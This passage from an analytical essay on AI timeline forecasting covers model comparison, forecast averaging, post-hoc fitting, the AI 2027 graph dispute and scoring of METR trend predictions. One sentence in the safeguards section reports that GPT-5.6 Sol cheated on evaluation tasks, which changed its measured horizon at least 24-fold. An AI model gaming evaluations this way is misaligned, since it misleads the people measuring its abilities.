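The program draws the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, which have a single peak and fall in a straight line to zero at each end. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032 in the note's introduction and mid-2032 in its list of results, but the difference matters little because the inputs are so uncertain.

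A reader can roughly reproduce this date by hand, assuming f starts at 37.5% and software efficiency keeps growing fivefold every year. The logistic function gives the growth in effective compute needed for f to reach 99%, and the assumed growth of software efficiency and computing gives the date.

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Approximate date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100 times | Early 2029 |
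| 2.85 (midpoint) | 2.1 million times | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2.1 billion times | End of 2034 |

The midpoint is within about a year of Kwa's median. His date is probably later because software growth in his simulations slows over time, even as AI does more of the research. So the forecast depends mostly on assuming that effective compute keeps growing more than tenfold a year for several years and that automation increases with it at a guessed rate.

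Kwa's own sensitivity analysis supports the same conclusion about the guessed rate. High values of 1/v and β delay 99% automation the most. A β of 0.9 gives dates around 2034, and dates after 2036 require high values of both. Labour's part in research matters surprisingly little, because human labour, automation and computing all grow quickly together.

Kwa concludes from this and similar models that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Much of the uncertainty is about whether either of those will happen. Every simulation uses the same schedule for labour and computing, so none includes a collapse in investment or a long regulatory pause. A forecaster who thinks either is possible has to add its probability separately.

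### How much the two models' agreement is worth

Kwa deliberately left out several parts of the AI Futures Model. His model doesn't use time horizons, so it has no d. It never reaches full automation, whereas the AI Futures Model's automation curve levels off above 100% (at 105% by default), which guarantees that AI eventually does all coding. His model also has no separate measure of research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. The AI Futures Model uses about six more parameters for this. These omissions tend to make the forecast date later.

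One simplification works the other way. Kwa's first equation multiplies labour by computing power, so unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. The AI Futures Project found that implausible and made computing power less able to replace labour. Kwa answers that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little to affect the result much.

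Unlike the smaller model, the larger one can forecast how quickly AI would improve after it had automated research. Its extra parts are justified for that purpose, but they also create more places for mistakes. In AI 2027's second forecasting method, titotal found a step that assumed horizons would double every three months, even though the simulation's own superexponential curve had already cut the doubling time to 1.2 months by that point.

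Kwa takes his result as evidence that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. This is reasonable, because a model without d and research taste still predicts very powerful AI in the 2030s. Those parts alone therefore don't produce the forecast.

The two models are not independent evidence. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, took some of his guesses from similar models, and chose a computing schedule that approximates the AI Futures Model's after 2030. Both models assume that effective compute drives automation along a logistic curve. If that assumption is wrong, or computing grows more slowly than expected, both will be wrong in the same direction. They also have different targets, one being the automation of 99% of AI research and the other the automation of all coding.

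### Why averaging can reduce error

If forecasters can't tell which model is best, they can combine several. In 1969, the economists John Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set, according to the summary of a reprint, *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010).

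Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the formula behind this result. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. With a weight of w on the first and 1 − w on the second, the combined error has

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

When both forecasts are equally accurate and get equal weight, this simplifies to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging cuts the typical error by 29%, because one forecast is often too early when the other is too late. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for Kwa's model and the one he started from, averaging cuts it by only 5%.

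If one forecast is more accurate, it should get more weight. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give the weight on the first forecast that minimizes the variance:

w = ( σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂ ) / ( σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ )

The table applies it to two forecasts with typical errors of 2 and 3 years.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Typical error with best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
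|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.96 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.95 years | 2.4 years |

With a correlation of 0.5 or more, equal weights do worse here than the better forecast alone. A weight of 1.24 on the better forecast gives the worse one a negative weight, which subtracts some of the error they share. Few forecasters would risk this when the correlation is only an estimate.

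### Equal weights, estimated weights and stacking

Simple averages of forecasts often beat averages weighted by past performance, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces this result through fifty years of research. In the M4 competition, a simple average of several methods came third on the yearly series.

One explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. Claeskens and colleagues show that a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased when its weights are estimated from the same data. The size of the added error depends on how many past outcomes the forecaster has. In the example with errors of 2 and 3 years and a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights would start to beat equal ones after about seven outcomes, according to a rough calculation that assumes errors are normally distributed and independent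 from one outcome to the next. If the typical errors were 2 and 2.2 years, it would take about 85 outcomes. AI timelines models have no past outcomes for the main dates they predict.

Better weights also help less when the future is hard to predict. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, splits each forecast's error into a part shared by all the forecasts and a part unique to that forecast. The best weights depend only on the unique parts, so they stay the same however large the shared part becomes. But when the shared part is large, using the best weights reduces the total error by only a small fraction.

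Elliott simulated three forecasts whose best weights were 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. When the shared error was as large as the best forecast's own error, equal weighting gave a mean squared error 26% higher than estimated weights did. The difference was 2% when the shared error was three times as large, and equal weighting was slightly better when it was four times as large. Shared errors usually grow with the forecast horizon, so carefully chosen weights are likely to help less for 2035 than for next year.

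Frazier and colleagues offer another explanation, that the usual tests seldom detect a real difference between weights. In their simulations, when the best weight was 25%, a test usually failed to reject equal weights with fewer than about 1,000 observations. Estimating the models and the weights together in a single step could avoid the problem, but that still takes a lot of data.

Stacking trains a second model to combine the forecasts. The forecaster runs the individual models on past dates, then fits the second model to find which combination of their out-of-sample predictions would have been most accurate. The second model can learn, for example, to give more weight to one method for steady series and to another for erratic ones. The runner-up in M4 used 42 features of each series to weight nine forecasting methods. It had 100,000 series from which to learn the weights, while AI forecasters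 would have only METR's single trend.

For AI timelines, then, equal weights are a sensible starting point. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) treats equal performance as a plausible default when nobody knows which model performs best, though that assumption alone doesn't make equal weights optimal.

Forecasters who weight models equally still have to decide what counts as a separate model. If someone averages five versions of an exponential with one logistic, exponential growth gets five sixths of the weight because people happened to publish more versions of it. One procedure described by Wang and colleagues first drops models that do worse than a naive benchmark, then removes one of any pair with highly correlated errors. If there are no past errors to compare, a forecaster can group models by their main assumptions, divide the weight between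 the groups, and divide each group's share among its members.

### Two curves with different dates

Averaging dates can produce a very poor forecast when the models describe different futures. In mid-2025, titotal drew several curves for Lifland's superhuman-coder threshold. One continued the fast growth of 2024–2025 and reached the threshold in mid-2029. Another continued METR's long-run trend and reached it in 2035. Suppose a forecaster considers these two curves equally likely, takes the later date as mid-2035, and gives each date a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year.

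A mixture, which statisticians also call a linear pool, keeps both possibilities:

probability of a date = ½ × (probability from the first curve) + ½ × (probability from the second)

The alternative is to average the two dates, which gives mid-2032, and keep the one-year standard deviation.

| | 50–50 mixture | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | Mid-2032 | Mid-2032 |
| Chance of arrival during 2032 | 0.6% | 38% |
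| Chance of arrival during 2029 | 19% | 0.6% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | 47% | 7% |
| 80% interval | August 2028 to May 2036 | March 2031 to October 2033 |

Both methods give the same mean. But the average makes 2032 the most likely year, though each curve gives it less than a 1% chance. With the average, someone whose plan depends on having until 2031 would see a 7% risk instead of a 47% one.

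Averaging makes sense when the two dates are noisy estimates of the same thing. If two teams fit the same exponential to different test suites and get different doubling times, the true doubling time may well lie between the two. The mixture is better suited to rival explanations, such as those that disagree about whether the speed-up since 2024 will last. If a partial slowdown is also plausible, the forecaster should add a curve for it rather than use the average in its place.

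Mixing several curves doesn't widen intervals that are too narrow within each curve. AI 2027 mixed exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth, but it used a single fixed value for the rate at which superexponential doubling times shrink. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi notes that the mixture was meant to represent uncertainty in general, but agrees with titotal that the individual parameters needed more uncertainty.

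### When every model shares an error

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. Suppose several models each predict a date, with a typical independent error of 2 years and a further error of 3 years that they all share. A single model is then typically wrong by 3.6 years, an average of two by 3.3 and an average of six by 3.1. Adding more models can't bring the typical error below 3 years. The predicted dates would differ only because of the 2-year errors, so a forecaster who used their spread as an error range would make it far too narrow.

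titotal's curves show how this can happen. There were six of them, each with a plausible argument for which data to count, and titotal endorsed none. The dates are when each would reach the two AI 2027 forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, starting from the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
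| AI 2027's superexponential with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth that gradually accelerates since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic growth with a ceiling of ten hours | Never | Never |

Five of the six curves give a date within about ten years, but their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. As titotal points out, most of them assume that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is possible soon, and that METR's time horizon is a reasonable measure of progress. The logistic drops the first assumption but keeps the third. If long horizons on METR's tasks turn out to be a poor indicator of research ability in AI, all six curves are tracking the wrong quantity, and another curve based on the same measure would have the same problem.

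Forecasters can reduce shared error by using different evidence. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) says that forecast errors are almost always positively correlated, often highly so, and recommends analysing different data or using different methods. For AI timelines, that could mean combining a time-horizon curve with a forecast based on randomized trials of how much AI speeds up research. Kwa's model partly does this by dropping the time horizon, but for now it relies instead on a guess about how much research AI already automates.

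### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal's six curves were also an argument about use, because the same data can support dates from 2026 to never. Hence titotal's preference for robust plans over a seventh forecast, to which the AI Futures Project replied that people who avoid numbers still end up assuming a date.

In the same reply, Lifland lists the kinds of evidence a person could use: a quantitative model, a model adjusted by intuition, a direct numerical guess, careful thought without numbers, or no thought about timelines at all. He relies mainly on the first two and says his newer models seem far better than his earlier, mostly intuitive estimates, though no skill scores yet support this judgement. The project compares its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which militaries find useful even though nobody expects a game to predict the course of a war.

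The project had earlier defended the AI 2027 forecast as the "least bad" timelines model available. One commenter on titotal's post rejected this defence, giving some weight to the forecasters' intuitions but arguing that curves chosen to match them were a different kind of evidence from plain trend extrapolation. The objection to the curves is sound. Even the most detailed model available can predict less accurately than a straight line, and nobody can rule that out until enough of its predictions can be checked.

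thezvi takes a stronger position in defence of flawed models. Decisions can't wait for a model that meets the standards of physics, so people should use the best probabilities they have, and in thezvi's view nobody has offered a better attempt than AI 2027. More uncertainty also makes both slower and faster progress more likely, so a critic who shows that the intervals are too narrow hasn't shown that the dates are too early. This last point is correct and easy to miss. The lack of a better attempt is a reason to consult the model, but it doesn't make the model's probabilities accurate.

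How accurate they need to be depends on the decision. Suppose preparing for an early arrival costs c, and avoids a loss of L if AI does arrive early. If p is the probability of an early arrival, preparing pays off on average when

p > c / L

With Lifland's settings, correcting errors in the AI 2027 model lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. If the loss from being unprepared is ten times the cost of preparing, preparing is worthwhile at either probability, so the corrections don't change the decision. If the loss is only two and a half times the cost, the break-even probability is 40%, so preparing is worthwhile at 55% but not at 30%.

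titotal's warning therefore applies most strongly to costly steps that are hard to undo, such as abandoning a degree or spending one's savings, which need a high and reliable probability to justify them. The AI Futures Project and thezvi are on firmer ground with cheap precautions, for which even a rough model is enough to show that the chance isn't negligible. A plan that works equally well for every date would avoid the dispute, but such plans aren't always available. Someone who wants to influence AI policy may need to take a government job now if AI will transform the economy within three years, but might do better to spend a decade gaining expertise if it will take thirty. Choosing between them takes a probability, even if it is a rough one.

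## Post-hoc fitting and how to prevent it

Even a rough probability is useful only if it comes from the evidence rather than from the date the forecaster already expected. People who build timelines models can usually see the predicted date change as they choose the data, the curve and the threshold. They are fitting post hoc if they let the date guide those choices and then present the fit as if it were a test.

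### How reasonable choices add up

The AI Futures Project's own forecast shows how the choice of starting date can change a result. The AI 2027 model started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 26 minutes when it came out on 7 August 2025. The doubling time is about seven months if counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release on 24 February, which matches METR's long-run trend. The project got about four months by counting from 1 April, when it published its model, which matches the faster recent trend. (The second figure should be 5.3 months, because the two dates are 4.2 months apart and the project counted 3.2.) There are good reasons for either starting date, and the project reported both results, but a forecaster could have reported only one without saying anything false.

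Most forecasts involve several such choices. The table lists five, with reasons that an honest forecaster could give.

| Choice | Options | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Data window | Since 2019, 2023 or 2024 | More data, or models more like future ones |
| Success rate | 50% or 80% | Better measured, or closer to useful work |
| Tasks | All, or unpublished only | More data, or less risk that the AI has seen them |
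| Curve | Constant doubling time, or each doubling 8% shorter | Simpler, or long tasks may share skills |
| Threshold | One month, one year or ten years of human work | Different views of what automation requires |

These choices make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations. Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, assumes that its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, and lowers either horizon by 40% when using only unpublished tasks. With METR's doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days for the three windows, the 72 dates run from December 2026 to July 2033. Twenty-one fall before 2028 and seven after 2030. Even with the threshold fixed at one working year, the other choices give dates from July 2027 to September 2031.

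A forecaster can end up with a biased date without trying all 72 combinations. They might start with one, get a date that looks wrong, reconsider the choice that seems weakest, and stop once the date looks right. Each step has a good reason, but the forecaster would not have reconsidered anything if the first date had looked right.

### False positives in psychology

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much this kind of freedom matters in experiments. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). They got this impossible result with real students and legitimate statistical methods, by using the freedom scientists normally have in collecting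 data and choosing what to report.

They then simulated 15,000 random datasets with no real effect for each of several situations, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show no effect | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
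| Run three versions of the experiment and drop one, or none | 12.6% |
| Both outcomes and extra people | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, extra people and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% for three tests. The three tests in the first row give only 9.5% because related outcomes tend to agree. Using all four freedoms gives about the same chance of a false positive as running 18 independent tests.

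Simmons and colleagues attribute post-hoc fitting to unclear rules combined with the wish for a significant result, not to malice. They cite research showing that people are good at reaching defensible conclusions that suit them. In about 30 psychology articles, they found cut-offs for discarding reaction times as "too slow" that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of the cut-offs was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them.

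Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) argues that each practice alone raises the false-positive rate to no more than 12.6%, and that using all four in every study would amount to fraud. This is a good reason not to read 60.7% as the share of published findings that are false. The percentages also don't apply to AI forecasts, which have no 5% error rate to start from. But such choices are harder to avoid in forecasting than in psychology, because extending a trend requires choosing a window, a curve and a threshold.

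### Why a prediction can be stronger evidence than a fit

Philosophers call it accommodation when a scientist builds a theory to match known data. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

*Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example of two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing only the first part, then predicts the rest accurately. Annie proposes hers after seeing everything, so she may have fitted the noise in all of the data. Penny could not have fitted noise she hadn't seen, and her success suggests that she didn't overfit the first part either, since an overfitted theory would probably have predicted badly.

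Penny has no advantage if both scientists propose the same theory. She also has none if their theories' AIC scores can be calculated and compared, because those scores already account for the risk of overfitting. Whether a theory came before or after the data matters when an outsider doesn't know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each case occurs in real science.

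AIC scores are rarely enough to rule out post-hoc fitting in AI timeline forecasts, because they account for the parameters in the final curve but not for the time windows and data exclusions the forecaster tried first. Readers also need to know how the forecaster chose the curve.

Data used to fit a model can also be strong evidence. The philosopher Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. If someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and 600 are black, the share is very probably within three percentage points of 60%. The same draws produce the estimate and support it, because nobody doubts that they were random. The philosopher John Worrall argues that data used to set a parameter support the result only if the theory containing that parameter has separate support. METR's measurements since 2019 therefore support a doubling time of 197 days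 for someone who already accepts exponential growth, and titotal's fitted α of 8.38% for someone who already accepts a curve with an end date. But the measurements give neither person much reason to accept that type of curve.

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the timing of a prediction does not in itself strengthen a hypothesis. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it, and those grounds strengthen it. By this reasoning, the AI Futures Project can support superexponential growth with conceptual arguments even though it had seen METR's data. But people judge their own arguments badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a scientist may sincerely think an adjustment fits naturally into a theory when colleagues can see that it doesn't. Outsiders then have reason to be more cautious about a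 fit to known data than about a successful prediction.

Forecasters should at least say whether they are presenting a prediction or a post-hoc fit. *State of the field*, a review of the debate over novel predictions, quotes the view that lying about this would be "akin to fabricating experimental results".

### titotal's six curves

The six curves that titotal drew show that many different trends can fit METR's data if forecasters may leave some of it out whenever they have a plausible argument for doing so. The table gives the argument for each curve and the date when the curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold.

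| Curve | Argument | Data it discounts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hyperexponential" | AI 2027 has the right type of curve, but each doubling takes 20% less time | Early models, as too weak to measure | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, Jurkovic's settings | Doublings get easier and AI speeds up research | None openly, but it fits the past poorly | End of 2026 |
| "New normal" | Agent training or step-by-step reasoning started a faster exponential | Everything before 2024 | Mid-2029 |
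| "Quadexp" | Progress is gradually accelerating, so use the simplest three-parameter curve that fits | None | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The recent speed-up may be noise or a one-time gain | None, but it gives the speed-up no special weight | 2035 |
| "Last gasp" | Recent gains will run out, as most technologies follow logistic curves | Everything before 2024 | Never |

The ten-hour ceiling on the last curve is arbitrary, as titotal says, and a higher one could fit as well.

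The two curves that use the whole series reach the threshold in 2031 and 2035. The dates before 2030 and the forecast of "never" all come from curves that discount the early data or fit them poorly, so the reasons for discounting those data matter. One good reason is that GPT-2 could barely act as an agent. But that reason supports both the "new normal" curve, which reaches the threshold in 2029, and the "last gasp" curve, which never does, so it can't justify either forecast. titotal also chose the six curves to show a wide range, so readers shouldn't treat their spread as a probability distribution.

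### The disputed AI 2027 graph

The AI 2027 website used a graph to explain why its authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph showed past time horizons with a curve rising steeply through them. Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, and Daniel Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph. titotal called it a "false graph". The table lists the main criticisms and the project's responses.

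| titotal's charge | AI Futures Project's answer |
|---|---|
| It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which make the curve look worse | Their horizons were too short to be meaningful. A later version included them. |
| It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 | A mistake, corrected on the website in July 2025 |
| The caption said each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10% | The higher figure roughly stood in for AI-assisted research, which the simplified curve left out |
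| The curve didn't follow its own caption: one early doubling took about 1.5 years and the next about one year | A bug, found well after the critique. The code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. |
| The published model didn't produce the curve | True. Lifland had planned to use a real simulation but ran out of time. The revised graph adds simulated curves and says it has been edited. |
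| Alexander and Kokotajlo presented new AI models' results on the graph as evidence for the forecast | They should have used a real simulation, but doing so would have made the results look like stronger evidence for early dates |

The project thinks titotal exaggerates the importance of the graph, because the caption never said that the timelines model had produced it. The project also says it set the simplified curve to reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the scenario, March 2027. That is a reasonable way to choose a parameter when illustrating a story. But it means the curve is not evidence that a superhuman coder will arrive in 2027, and a reader of the original page couldn't have known that.

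The project's answer about new results is partly right. In 2025, its curve ran above the central simulation among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, so models that landed on the curve were ahead of that simulation. This is evidence for faster growth, but it doesn't show that growth was superexponential, because a fast exponential could have passed through the same points. The project accepts that the results were minor evidence, mostly about the speed of doubling. Kokotajlo said when he posted them that it was "way too early to call".

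### The fit that the simulation didn't use

AI 2027's program used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the logistic curve in its documentation, which was fitted to RE-Bench scores. titotal first called this a falsehood, believing the write-up never mentioned the dates. The dates were in a table, and titotal apologised for the word "falsehood" but still found the write-up misleading. The AI Futures Project denied that it was misleading.

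The project gave two reasons for departing from the fit. METR had reported no new best score in the first three months of 2025, so the fit probably rose slightly too fast, and Lifland thought it allowed for too little uncertainty. These reasons explain Lifland's interval, which was much wider and had a later median. They don't explain Jurkovic's, which ran from August 2025 to November 2026, earlier than the fit's 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027. Correcting a fit that rose too fast should have made the dates later. Jurkovic may have had a good reason, but without a record of it, readers can't tell an informed adjustment from a preference for an early date.

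The project dropped RE-Bench from its newer model. It basically agrees with titotal that this part of the forecast had no point, and blames much of the problem on time pressure.

### Correcting, learning and adjusting

A forecaster who changes a model may be correcting an error, learning from new data, or adjusting the model until the answer seems right. All three can move the predicted date by the same amount, so a reader can't tell them apart without a record of what the forecaster did.

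| What the forecaster did | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Corrected an error | A description of the intended calculation from before the fix, and results from the old and new code with identical inputs |
| Learned from new data | Results from the unchanged model with and without the new data |
| Adjusted until the answer seemed right | A log of every version tried, with its date and the reason for rejecting it |

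The correction of the bug in AI 2027's research speeds is fairly well documented. The project published the corrected code and reported the effect of this change alone. The impossible past speeds in titotal's backcast were also evidence of an error, regardless of what anyone thought of the predicted date. The project admits that its write-ups weren't precise enough to prove what Lifland had intended. Its best evidence that he hadn't meant to multiply the whole speed is that the original code stored each speed minus 1, which would otherwise have been odd.

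Another change is harder to classify. By December 2025, the project had raised its median estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. GPT-5's measured horizon could have justified some of this, but the project says the new evidence wasn't the main reason, so rerunning the old model with the new data would not account for the change.

Fixing real errors can still bias a forecast if the forecaster looks for them selectively. Suppose a program has ten errors. Five each make the forecast date three months earlier and five each make it three months later, so they cancel out. A forecaster who looks for errors only when the date seems too late will tend to find the five that delay it. Fixing only those leaves the forecast 15 months too early.

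Outside critics reduce this risk because they look for different errors than the forecasters do. The AI Futures Project offered to pay people for finding mistakes and gave $500 each to the critics titotal and Peter Johnson. But critics who think a predicted date is too early have little reason to look for errors that make it too late, so it helps to also have critics who think it is too late.

### Safeguards and their costs

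Forecasters can fix the window, success rate, exclusions, curve, threshold and test in a dated public document before they run the model. Simmons and colleagues similarly ask researchers to decide when they will stop collecting data before they start. In one of their simulations, a researcher began with 10 people in each of two groups, added one person to each group at a time, and tested after every addition. The researcher stopped when the result was significant or each group had 50 people. This gave a false positive 22% of the time. Forecasters take the same risk if they check every new AI model against their curve but publish only when one fits it.

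A fixed plan can't cover everything. A plan written in 2025 would probably not have included a rule for counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and the choice of rule changed the model's horizon by a factor of at least 24. A forecaster in that position should depart from the plan, explain why, and give the result under each reasonable rule. A plan is also of limited use for data the forecaster has already seen, because knowing the results can shape the plan.

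Publishing the code lets others check whether the model matches its description. titotal needed the public code to discover that the AI 2027 program used no RE-Bench fit. Each version needs a date and fixed inputs. titotal noticed that the program seemed to start its simulations from the current date, so running it on a later day might give a different forecast. Preparing code for publication takes time and exposes the forecasters' mistakes. The published code also leaves out the versions they rejected.

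A forecaster can keep a preferred date from influencing the inputs by estimating them without seeing the output, as Lifland did for d. This works fully only once, because after seeing the output the forecaster knows what the inputs imply. A larger team can have one person choose the values and another run the program. Either way, the forecaster temporarily gives up a useful check, since an absurd output is often the first sign of a bug. One solution is to record the blind estimates, look at the result, and publish any later changes beside the originals.

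Reporting every reasonable specification would show readers all 72 dates in the example above instead of one, and which choices affect the date most. But someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable. The spread of dates is also not a probability interval, because adding ten more versions of one curve would shift it without adding evidence. Simmons and colleagues have an easier rule for excluded data, which is to report the result with and without the exclusion. For the AI 2027 graph, this would have meant adding two points and a sentence explaining why the authors discounted them.

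Holding back data lets a forecaster test a model on points it wasn't fitted to, but it makes the fit less precise, which matters most when the series is short. Leaving out the last three of eleven evenly spaced measurements makes the standard error of a straight line's slope about 60% larger. The test loses its value if the forecaster changes the model after a failure and tries the same three points again. In AI forecasting, nearly everyone has already seen the existing measurements, so the best test data will come from AI models that companies haven't yet released.

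Finally, forecasters can name results that would count against their model. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. By that standard, the change in doubling times is a better test of AI 2027's superexponential curve than a single new horizon measurement. The curve implies that the doubling time falls by 41% over five doublings, so the forecasters could have said in April 2025 that they would halve their probability of superexponential growth if it fell by less than 20%. With AI 2027's central settings, five doublings would have taken about 18 months, and noisy measurements might still have led the forecasters to doubt a correct curve. A lower cut-off would make that mistake less likely but would also make it easier for a wrong curve to pass.

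## Scoring published AI forecasts and revising them

A model that predicts a date in 2030 usually also implies something about next year, so forecasters can start checking it before 2030. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists several predictions for the end of 2026: AI would speed up AI software research 1.9 times, and the leading company would have annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. One run of the timelines model that matches the scenario's speed puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks by then.

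Before the result is known, forecasters should fix the exact measure, the date, their probability or interval, and a baseline forecast for comparison. If they choose the baseline later, they can pick one that did badly.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

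q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is smallest when the stated probability p equals the forecaster's actual belief q, so the rule is proper. Scoring by the absolute difference between p and the outcome o is improper because forecasters can lower their expected error by exaggerating. Someone who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from saying 70% but only 0.30 from saying 100%.

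Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the 80% horizon will pass 40 hours this year, and the baseline, which extends the old trend, gives 10%. If it happens, the model scores 0.49 and the baseline 0.81. If it doesn't, the model scores 0.09 and the baseline 0.01. It takes an average over many questions to show which forecaster is better.

Forecasters can score intervals with the interval score, which is also proper. It equals the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. For example, METR's 50% horizon doubled 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. An 80% interval of 1.1 to 1.6 doublings would have scored 0.5 + 10 × 0.8, or 8.5, while an interval of 0 to 3 would have scored 3. If the horizon had doubled 1.3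 times, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 0.5 against 3.

### METR's 2025 trend a year later

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published their doubling time of 207 days. The simplest test is to start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and extend the trend to the release dates of later models.

| Model | Days later | Trend | METR's measurement | Error |
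|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.0 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 minutes | 719 minutes | 1.9 doublings |

METR's trend was too low every time, by 1.35 doublings on average. Assuming no change would have been wrong by 2.6 doublings, so the trend's skill against that baseline is 0.48. AI 2027's central doubling time of 4.5 months would have been wrong by 0.7 doublings, so its skill against METR's trend is also 0.48.

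These three errors are related. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled every 188 days, close to the old trend, so the second error mostly repeats the first. All three also depend on the same starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon. If its true horizon was two hours, which is within the usual error for a single model, the first two errors almost disappear. A forecast that started from METR's fitted line instead of one model would have different errors.

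The last measurement is also uncertain. It includes METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting program, while the other horizons in the table come from January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". But even the low end, five hours, is well above the 191 minutes the trend implied. The horizon almost certainly doubled faster than every 207 days over the year, though this test can't show how much faster.

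The result also depends on which horizon the forecaster scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The next table starts each forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the same measure.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | At 207 days per doubling | At 4.5 months per doubling |
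|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, new tasks | 320 minutes | 150 minutes | 239 minutes |
| 50% horizon, original tasks | 289 minutes | 147 minutes | 235 minutes |
| 80% horizon, original tasks | 27 minutes | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |

The faster rate was closer on both 50% measures. On the 80% horizon, which is what the AI 2027 model forecast, both rates were too high, but METR's slower rate was closer. This comparison covers only one AI model, whose 80% horizon was unusually short for its 50% horizon. Still, a forecaster who could choose the measure after seeing the results could make either rate look more accurate.

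### How fast reality moved compared with AI 2027

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their scenario by estimating a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure averages very different results:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, so AI made 2.5 of the predicted 13 points.
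- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
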